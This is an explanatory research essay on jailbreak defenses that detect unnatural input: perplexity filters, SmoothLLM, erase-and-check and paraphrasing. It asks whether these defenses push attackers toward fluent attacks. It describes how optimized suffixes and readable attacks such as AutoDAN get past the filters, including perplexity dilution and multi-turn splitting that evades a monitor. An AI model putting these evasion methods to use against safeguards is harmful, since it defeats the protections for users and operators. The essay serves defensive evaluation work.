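# Do defenses that detect unnatural inputs push attackers toward fluent, harder-to-detect attacks?

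## What is an attack artifact, and what would count as a stronger attacker?

Developers try to keep large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping with crimes, weapons or harassment. Some people try to get that help anyway, and many of their attempts look strange. Some contain strings of junk that no ordinary user would type. One family of defenses uses a detector to block incoming text that looks unnatural, without judging whether the request is harmful.

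An attacker who can achieve the same result with natural-looking text evades the detector, so the defense may favor attackers who write well. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says that attacks that read well have already become more noteworthy because many defenses filter out text that reads badly. This causal claim is plausible, but "stronger attacker" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

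### Refusals and how people get around them

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, which gives it most of its abilities. Later, safety training teaches it to answer certain requests with a refusal, a reply in which it declines to help. In early versions of safety training, people rated the model's answers and developers used the ratings to train it. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human ratings for harmlessness with the judgments of a model working from written principles.

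A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Training also rewards a model for following instructions, and a request can make this conflict with refusing, for example by asking the model to play a character who never refuses. The second is mismatched generalization. A model's abilities come from much larger and more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code or cipher, without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues' attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3,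 the leading models of spring 2023.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the user is usually the victim, not the attacker. Somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this against real products, including Bing's chat service. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults.

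Defenses have improved against both. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half the time if they had ten attempts.

### Where the gibberish comes from

Most attacks are readable. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) sorts them by how attackers produce them. People wrote the earliest ones, wrapping a request in a role or a story. More recent ones often come from a second language model, which writes a prompt, reads the target model's reply and tries again. These prompts look like ordinary conversation. Unreadable attacks come from a third source, automated search.

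Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known search of this kind. It looks for an optimized suffix, a short string that an attacker appends to a forbidden request, and it scores each candidate by a single quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

The lower this number is, the more likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing, and a reply that begins that way tends to go on to comply. The formula doesn't measure whether the suffix is grammatical, sensible or likely to appear in human writing, so a string of junk that raises the probability of agreement scores better than a clear sentence that doesn't.

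This objective usually produces gibberish, but readable fragments can turn up by accident. Zou and colleagues noticed pieces of recognizable instructions in some of their suffixes, and had the impression that this happened more often when the search had to satisfy several prompts and models at once.

*Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of the method and used AI agents to design more. The best new algorithm succeeded every time against a Meta model specially trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. But *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran the search on three models of increasing size and found that success fell as the models grew. A detector that blocks gibberish removes only one of the attacker's options.

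### Perplexity

The standard way to put a number on unnatural text is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

To compute perplexity, the scoring model assigns each token a probability given everything before it. We then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiate the result. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity can therefore be read as the number of equally likely choices the model had, on average, for each token. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

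Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which is only loosely related to the text's meaning or intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small and old model. A four-word sentence calling a film good has a perplexity of about 137. Swapping "good" for "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237. Doubling the last letter of "good" instead, a typo that would not confuse a reader, raises it to 1,045.

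This looseness produces errors on harmless text. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran perplexity filters on ordinary instructions and found a false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged) of about one in ten. They called that rate untenable for a filter that simply discards flagged queries.

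### What an attack can do without

An artifact is a detectable feature of an attack that comes from the method used to make it and isn't needed to cause the harm. For example, suppose shoplifters hide goods under heavy coats, which makes them easy to spot in July. The coat is an artifact because they could hide the goods another way. A guard who stops everyone in a winter coat will catch thieves until they change their clothes, and will also stop some honest customers who feel the cold. A guard who compares bags with receipts is checking for unpaid goods, which every thief must carry out of the shop.

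A jailbreak has to get the model to supply forbidden content at some point. A prompt injection has to shift authority, so that text from a source with no right to direct the agent ends up directing it. High perplexity is an artifact in both cases because the attacks can work without it.

Research on malicious software has a close technical match for this distinction. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files and looked for "conserved features", which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. Traditional statistical methods failed to identify these features. That makes sense, since such methods look for whatever separates malicious files from benign ones in the sample, and an incidental feature may do that better than a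 conserved one.

With language models, an artifact that the harm does not need may still be hard for the attacker to drop. A search that has only ever had to maximize the model's agreement may do much worse once its output must also read well. An artifact can also be essential to a particular method without being essential to the harm. According to Wei and colleagues, a jailbreak that puts a request into cipher works because safety training never covered anything so odd. Without the cipher, only the plain request remains, and the model refuses it. Blocking such an artifact ends the method, and the attacker has to find another one.

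### Fluent does not mean undetectable

A fluent attack is text with the statistical properties of ordinary language, whether a person or a program wrote it. A semantic attack is a fluent attack that works through its meaning or framing, so it has no separate string that a defender could remove. A suffix that a search has made readable would be fluent but not semantic, because deleting it would still disable the attack.

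An attack can be written in flawless English and still stand out to a reader who knows the trick. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attempts to fool AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. It asked 16 people who knew the possible attacks to identify the answers that had been tampered with. They caught attacks that inserted formulaic passages, such as appeals to authority or to popular opinion, in 95% to 100% of cases. When an attack steered the writing of the whole answer instead, they flagged 14% of the answers, compared with 12% of the answers that had not been tampered with. These attacks were not jailbreaks, but the same point applies to jailbreaks.

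Text can have low perplexity without being fluent, because repetition makes it easy to predict. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), malicious documents that repeated themselves had a perplexity of 14.4, below the average for clean documents. A person would notice the repetition, but the perplexity score would not reveal it. Evidence that an attack passes a perplexity filter therefore does not establish that it reads like ordinary language or that it escapes detection, which each need their own evidence.

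### How to count successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. It is usually hard to compare across studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between different quantities, because the studies differ in how many tries they allow, who judges success and which harmful requests they start from.

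The number of tries alone can outweigh the difference between a weak attack and a strong one. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, one short suffix worked on 47.4% of test requests to GPT-3.5. When they counted a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, the figure was 86.6%. If tries were independent, an attack with a 7% chance per try would succeed about half the time over ten tries. The method of judging success also matters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that checking only how a reply begins substantially overstates success compared with having a capable model read it.

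Attackers also differ in what they know about the defense. A static attack comes from a fixed collection and isn't changed to suit the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned to beat that particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also object to testing a new defense with an unchanged generic search from earlier work, because the resulting attack is optimized but not adaptive. The gap between static and adaptive attacks varies with the model and the defenses. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with one small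 model, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. With a second model, the gap was about half as wide.

The distinction is decisive for a detector of artifacts because a static test holds the attacker's behavior fixed, and the dispute is about how the attacker will respond to the detector.

### Four claims in one question

Do such detectors make attackers stronger? The question bundles four claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

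The first is displacement, in which attackers whose method no longer works switch to one that already existed. Showing this requires data on what attackers attempted before and after the detector was introduced, ideally compared with a similar service that has no detector. Counting only successful attacks isn't enough, because a filter that blocks all gibberish raises the fluent share of successful attacks to 100% even if no attacker has changed anything. Role-play jailbreaks had been spreading on social media since ChatGPT's first release, before Zou and colleagues published their search, so a later move toward role-play would be displacement at most.

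Innovation requires more, namely that somebody developed a new attack method that would not have been worth developing without the defense. A method that appears after a detector may have been developed for other reasons. For example, attacks written by a second language model read like ordinary conversation, but they also need no access to the victim's internals, and *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* mentions both properties when it adopts these attacks. An attack whose objective contains an explicit term for low perplexity is better evidence, since few attackers would accept that extra constraint if no defense were checking perplexity. NIST notes that such attacks exist.

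The third claim is that the new methods also work better without a detector. Suppose that on an undefended model a gibberish suffix succeeds 80% of the time and a fluent attack 50%. With a filter, the figures might become 0% and 50%. The fluent attack now looks far better, but the filter has pushed attackers toward a method that is weaker on an undefended model. If the undefended figures were reversed, the filter would have pushed them toward a stronger one. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing both attacks on the same undefended model, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Researchers who set out to beat a filter have little reason to run that comparison.

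The last claim, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to install a detector, is that total harm ends up higher with a detector than without one. Total harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. A detector could prompt real innovation by attackers and still lower total harm, if it makes attacks difficult or expensive enough that many attackers give up. It could also raise total harm without any innovation, if the defender feels safe and drops some other safeguard, or if fluent attacks go unnoticed for longer and each does more damage. An attack success rate measures only the second of these three factors.

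## How do defenses that look for artifacts work, and what do they miss?

In the three months after Zou and colleagues published their search for optimized suffixes in July 2023, other researchers proposed several defenses. Each exploits a different oddity of the suffixes. Perplexity filters depend on the text being improbable, SmoothLLM on it being fragile, erase-and-check on it being separable from the request, and paraphrasing on its exact wording. A suffix that reads well would get past a perplexity filter, but the other three defenses might still stop it.

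### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a scoring model to compute the perplexity of the user's prompt and blocks the prompt if the perplexity exceeds a threshold. It relies on attacks having higher perplexity than nearly all harmless prompts.

Because perplexity comes from an average, a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a request has forty ordinary tokens that average 3 nats of surprise each (a nat is the unit of $-\log p$ when the logarithm is natural), and the attacker appends twenty tokens that average 9. Then

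$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{whole}} = \exp\left(\frac{40 \cdot 3 + 20 \cdot 9}{60}\right) = e^{5} \approx 148, \qquad \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{suffix}} = e^{9} \approx 8{,}100.$$

With a threshold of 1,000, the whole prompt passes, although the suffix alone scores eight times that. If the request had 200 ordinary tokens, the whole prompt's score would drop to about 35.

A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short chunks of the prompt separately and blocking the prompt if any chunk scores too high. This causes more false alarms, since a web address or a line of code in a single chunk can get a harmless prompt blocked. The window also has to suit the attack, because ordinary tokens in the same window as the suffix lower the average. A ten-token window with five ordinary tokens and five suffix tokens averages 6 nats, for a perplexity of about 400, and would pass.

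Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 attack prompts from Zou and colleagues' search and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words and short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

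The best single threshold, 997, therefore misclassified many prompts. Alon and Kamfonas did better with a small classifier that used the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. Length helped because the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity tended to be short, while a suffix makes an attack long. On test data the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text. Length is another artifact, so adding it helped the classifier recognize the output of this particular search but did not make it better at recognizing harm.

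Jain and colleagues tried both kinds of filter on five small open models, with each model scoring the prompts it received. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with no attack attached, so none of those requests tripped the filter on its own. This is sensible because the model's own training handles plain harmful requests, which leaves the filter to catch whatever an attacker adds.

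At most 1% of the suffix attacks on any model passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed a filter with a ten-token window. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues thought the filters could still be useful if a flag sent the prompt to another defense, or helped a company identify malicious users, instead of ending the conversation.

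These results are from 2023, and the attacks were not designed to read well, although Jain and colleagues also found that the search methods of that time struggled when a perplexity term was added to the objective. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* later refined the measurement by shrinking the window to individual tokens and using the surrounding text to help identify suspicious ones.

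*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexity scores from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold of 1,000 chosen for GPT-2 means little for another model. It also describes perplexity as now a de facto constraint on attacks, because perplexity filters are established and many newer jailbreak methods implicitly enforce fluency. This is some evidence that filters have shaped the attacks researchers design, but much weaker evidence about criminals, who may never have encountered such a filter.

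### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on the observation that optimized suffixes break easily. Unaltered suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2, both open models. When the researchers randomly changed a tenth of the characters in each suffix, success fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. In contrast, most people could still follow a role-play prompt with a tenth of its letters wrong, and so could a capable model.

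SmoothLLM makes several copies of the incoming prompt, randomly alters a small percentage of the characters in each, and sends all of them to the model. A judge then labels each reply as jailbroken or safe, and the user receives one of the replies with the more common label.

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With $N$ independent copies, the chance of a safe reply is

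$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this comes to more than 99% when $\alpha = 0.8$ and about 3% when $\alpha = 0.2$. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so it helps only when the random edits disable the attack more often than not.

To turn this into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues need a value for $\alpha$. They assume that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. They then calculate how often random edits to the whole prompt will change at least $k$ characters of the suffix. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that consist of a request plus a brittle suffix, but doesn't cover prompts without a suffix.

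Even for real suffixes the assumption is too neat. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, write that it "rarely holds in practice". They changed different numbers of characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some value of $k$. For one kind of edit on Llama 2, the curve that fit their data was

$$\text{success}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

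which never goes below 1.3%. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least $k$ altered characters still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. On this curve six altered characters are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A defender can measure $\varepsilon$ on known attacks, which makes the new guarantee more honest, but the value holds only for attacks that resemble the ones measured.

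SmoothLLM had some effect on readable attacks. Robey and colleagues tested it against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the prompt. Across four models, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter. The reduction ranged from a halving on Vicuna and GPT-4 to 29-fold on GPT-3.5. Defenses built around suffixes can therefore stop some fluent text, at least when a machine wrote the text and the target was a model from 2023.

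The defense lowers the quality of the model's answers and takes extra computing time. With twenty copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote, then answers the original prompt, did not lose quality on a test of instruction following.

Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker's search needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM usually needs no more than 20 per prompt. I don't put much weight on this comparison, because attackers can reuse a suffix, while the defender has to run extra queries on every prompt, including harmless ones. With ten copies per prompt, the defender's extra queries outnumber the attacker's after about 28,000 prompts, which is very few for a popular chatbot.

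### Erase-and-check

Newer searches, which produce natural-looking text, could already bypass perplexity filters, so Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of $d$ tokens. It runs a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless, on the original prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, erase-and-check labels the original prompt harmful.

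The guarantee follows almost immediately. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and appends a string $s$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so if the filter would have caught the plain request, erase-and-check catches the attack. Averaged over a set of harmful requests,

$$\text{detection rate on } (P + s) \;\geq\; \text{detection rate of the filter on } P \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ with } |s| \leq d.$$

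A defender can therefore compute the guaranteed rate without running any attacks. That rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, though they tested the classifier on only 120 requests.

When Kumar and colleagues tuned suffixes against the small classifier alone, twenty tokens were enough to make it label every harmful request as safe. Checking a random 30% of the versions shortened by deleting tokens brought detection back above 90%.

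The argument for erase-and-check applies to a suffix in perfect English as well as to gibberish, provided that the suffix is short enough and the attacker leaves the request itself unchanged. Unlike the perplexity filter, erase-and-check uses a filter that looks for harm, and the artifact it relies on is that the request and the added string can be separated. A semantic attack can't be separated this way. If a role-play scenario carries the request, deleting the end leaves a shorter role-play scenario, and none of the versions checked is a plain request that the filter is known to catch.

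Attackers can also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to a block inserted anywhere in the prompt and to tokens scattered through it, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. With just six scattered tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt.

Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. With up to twenty tokens deleted from the end, erase-and-check passed 97% to 98% of harmless prompts. That looks better than the perplexity filters' results, but Kumar and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate their harmless prompts, and real users' prompts are probably messier.

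### Paraphrasing

A paraphrase defense instructs another model to reword the incoming prompt, rather than trying to detect anything in it. The target model then answers the reworded version. The assumption is that rewording keeps the user's request but removes whatever made the attack work.

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the prompts. The success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, almost exactly the rates at which the two models complied with harmful requests that had no suffix. On Alpaca, paraphrasing only reduced success from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca already complied with 95% of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing thus removed the suffix's effect, and the outcome then depended on whether the model refused the request. ChatGPT also occasionally refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which provided an unintended second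 check.

Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of the answers by 10% to 15% on a standard test. Sometimes ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and the target model then thanked the user for the information. An attacker who knows which paraphraser is used can also attack it directly. Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string.

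Against a semantic attack, a better paraphraser may be worse for the defender, because a faithful rewording preserves the manipulative story. Two later defenses that combine rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote have the same problem. Semantic smoothing makes several copies of the prompt using methods such as paraphrasing, summarizing and translating. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words in each copy and has the model fill in the gaps.

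Jain and colleagues also tested a milder form of rewriting, in which they split words into unusual fragments before the model processed them, hoping to break up the token combinations that a suffix depends on. This reduced the suffixes' success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. But the success rate of plain harmful requests, with no attack attached, rose from 6% to 11%. Models seem to learn refusals on normally written text, so a defense that garbles the input can weaken the refusals along with the attack.

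### The 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these ideas directly in *Breaking the Assumptions*, using attacks with no removable string. The attacks were 100 semantic jailbreaks that relied on personas, role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They collected most of the prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and wrote some themselves. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models, first with no defense and then behind each of five defenses. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the pattern each defense should produce if its assumption failed.

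Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled the replies, and three people checked a subset of its labels. The audit has 13,800 records, including those from a separate test on longer conversations. The mean attack success rate was 13.33% with no defense and between 10.66% and 16.00% with a defense. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Pratap and colleagues measured for single prompts.

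| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

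Across 600 conversations, the perplexity signal never exceeded any of the five thresholds tested. This agrees with Alon and Kamfonas, whose classifier missed every human-written jailbreak.

Erase-and-check had the same success rate, 13.16%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, even though the 50% cut removed 198 tokens on average. For any given prompt, the versions were either all safe or all unsafe. We would expect this if the attack is spread throughout the prompt.

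Pratap and colleagues also emphasize that defenses can backfire. In 11 of the 30 pairs of a model and a defense, attacks succeeded more often than against the same model undefended. I think this count exaggerates the danger. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defense, so in 20 of the 30 pairs the success rate could not fall. In the other ten pairs, it fell in six and rose in four.

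The defenses can't have caused some of the increases. As published, a perplexity filter and erase-and-check each either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can make a model comply with a prompt it would otherwise refuse. Yet Gemma went from 0% to 5% behind the perplexity filter, and DeepSeek from 0% to 11% behind erase-and-check.

Unless the audit's versions of these defenses did something more, such shifts must come from random variation between runs or from errors by the judge. With erase-and-check, these shifts add 2.67 percentage points to the mean, as much as the largest gap between any defense's mean and the undefended mean, so the differences between the means could easily be noise.

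Phi-4's improvement from 24% to 11% behind the perplexity filter also needs careful interpretation. The perplexity signal never triggered, so it can't explain the improvement. A secondary rule based on token ratios stopped 803 of the 3,000 records, so any real benefit probably came from that rule.

In one of the two larger changes, the attack success rate against Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos leave the role-play intact but disturb the surface text that the model had learned to refuse. This explanation is plausible, since the experiment with fragmented words also supports it. But the statistical evidence for the increase is modest ($p \approx 0.03$, uncorrected for the many comparisons in the table). Misjudged replies may also have contributed. Robey and colleagues had noticed that some judges count a confused reply about garbled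 text as a jailbreak, although this happened with heavier edits.

In the other large change, self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28% ($p < 0.001$). The same defense appeared to increase the rate on Phi-4, but that increase was half as large and much less well supported.

The choice of prompts could make the defenses look either stronger or weaker than they are. Nobody tuned the prompts against the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these prompts did. The prompts had also been circulating publicly, and four models refused every one, likely because their developers had already trained against such prompts. The audit therefore couldn't measure much benefit from adding a defense to those four models.

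The audit also lacks a control. All of its prompts were semantic, so it didn't check whether these implementations would have stopped the optimized suffixes they were designed for. If a perplexity filter never flags anything, the attacks may be fluent or the filter may be badly configured. The older results make fluency the more likely explanation here, but running some gibberish through the same setup would have shown whether the filter worked.

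Even with these problems, comparing the audit with the 2023 results shows that attackers facing a perplexity filter have an obvious reason to switch from gibberish suffixes to role-play prompts. Jain and colleagues' filters almost always caught gibberish suffixes, while the audit's perplexity detector flagged none of the role-play prompts. Attackers wouldn't need to invent anything, because anyone could copy these prompts from Reddit. However, the audit used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show whether attackers actually switched.

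In a separate experiment, Pratap and colleagues spread each harmful goal over four turns, so that every message looked harmless on its own, and had a monitor check the accumulated conversation after each turn. Attacks succeeded in 42.10% of 6,000 conversations. The success rate was 75.7% against DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt when undefended, and 5.0% against OLMo. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the failed ones.

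The difference between the 42.10% and the 13.33% for undefended single prompts doesn't show that the monitor made things worse, because the attacks were different and the longer conversations were never run without a monitor. Pratap and colleagues also chose the monitor's rule for raising an alarm, because the published design left it open. The original monitor had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark, where they think the individual steps looked more suspicious.

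## How hard is it to make an optimized attack read as ordinary text?

An attacker facing a perplexity filter can copy a role-play prompt from the internet. Automated search has the advantage of supplying almost unlimited new attacks, but these must be readable to get past the filter. Generating readable attacks automatically looked difficult in September 2023, but two research groups had done it by the end of October.

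### The defenders' own test

Jain and colleagues tried to beat their own perplexity filters. They combined the loss from Zou and colleagues' search, which rewards agreement, with another that falls as the suffix becomes more predictable:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much readability counts in the search. At $\alpha = 0$ the search is the same as the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ignores the attack objective. The experiment tested six values of $\alpha$ on 100 harmful requests.

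At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all the suffixes passed the filter that scores the whole prompt, and about 20% passed the filter with a ten-token window. But models complied about as often as they did without a suffix, and less often than that when readability was given more weight.

Some of the difficulty came from the default suffix length of twenty tokens. With $\alpha$ still at 0.1, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for twenty-token ones, and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 17%. If passing and succeeding were independent, about 17% of the ten-token suffixes would do both, compared with 5% of the twenty-token ones.

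Optimized attacks read as gibberish mostly because of how the search works. The models under attack have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about $32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$ possible suffixes of twenty tokens. If ordinary text offers about 100 plausible choices for each token, only about $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ of those suffixes read like ordinary text. That is still an enormous number, and some of them may be effective attacks. But a search that starts from meaningless text and swaps one token at a time is unlikely to find them, because most single swaps ruin a good sentence.

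Images are easier to attack because every pixel can shift slightly, and an attacker can calculate which way to shift all of them at once. Jain and colleagues would have expected an image optimizer to "quickly melt through the combined objective". They estimated that existing attacks on language models needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. Attackers had broken the detectors proposed for images, even when the detectors' internals were secret. Jain and colleagues thought filters might hold up better for text, though they said text optimizers might improve rapidly or might stay weak.

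### Two readable attacks within weeks

The difficulty changed in October 2023, when two groups independently published attacks called AutoDAN. The name refers to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of human-written role-play prompts.

In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a search that writes new text from left to right, as a language model does, and chooses each token for both readability and its contribution to the attack. This suits language better than editing a string of fixed length, because changing an early word can change the meaning of everything after it. The attack goal largely determines the choice where many words would read well, but has little effect where only one would.

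*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead started from human-written jailbreaks and improved them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. A language model did some of the rewording, which kept the text readable.

Both groups cite perplexity filters in their abstracts as a reason for the work. Zhu and colleagues describe gibberish attacks as "detectable by perplexity-based filters" and say their method produces "readable prompts that bypass perplexity filters while maintaining high attack success rates". Liu and colleagues criticize earlier searches for producing prompts "susceptible to detection through basic perplexity testing".

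This is the most direct evidence that artifact detectors lead people to develop new attacks, because the developers named the detector as a motive. But these developers were academic researchers, who can publish a paper by beating a published defense.

Besides evading the filters, both groups wanted to automate attacks that until then took human effort. Zhu and colleagues also wanted readable attacks partly because these help explain why jailbreaks work. They cite a search by Jones and others that included a perplexity term in March 2023, before Jain and colleagues' filters, though its readable prompts were at most three tokens long. The filters probably accelerated a line of research that would have continued without them.

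### What readability cost in 2023

Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with Zou and colleagues' original search and with a version of that search that penalizes high perplexity. They set their filter's threshold to flag 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. The table shows the medians or averages they reported. Success rates are percentages, measured on requests that the search had not trained on. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an attack counted as a success only if the prompt and reply also passed Microsoft Azure's harm filters.

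| Attack | Suffix perplexity | Vicuna, no filter | Vicuna, perplexity filter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 287,884 | 96.4 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Search with perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Readable attack | 12 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 58.9 | 28.9 |

On undefended Vicuna, the readable attack's success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the unreadable attack's. With the filter in place, the readable attack succeeded more often. To push its success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of harmless prompts.

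The middle row also qualifies Jain and colleagues' result. With a similar penalty, the old search still succeeded 86.9% of the time on Vicuna, and its main problem was that most of its suffixes were still too strange to pass. The implementations differed, and Zhu and colleagues here counted any reply without certain refusal phrases as a success, which by their own check overstated success on Vicuna by 10%. Even so, combining the two goals was more feasible in 2023 than the first experiment suggested.

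Liu and colleagues found that making attacks read as ordinary text did not consistently make them less successful. When a language model judged the replies, their attack succeeded more often than the original search on Vicuna (92% versus 88%) and Llama 2 (66% versus 43%), but less often on Guanaco (94% versus 98%). It was also faster, taking about 12 minutes per attack instead of 15.

But their search started from jailbreaks that people had already discovered. In a simpler version of the method, starting from a generic prompt of similar length instead reduced success on Llama 2 from 42% to 28%. The people who wrote the original jailbreaks had therefore already done part of the work of making a readable attack.

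### Comparing attacks under one filter

These studies are hard to compare because they used different filters, models and amounts of computation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues tried to fix this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* by making every attack pass the same fluency test and recording how much computation it used. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, requires attacks to resemble text that people actually write.

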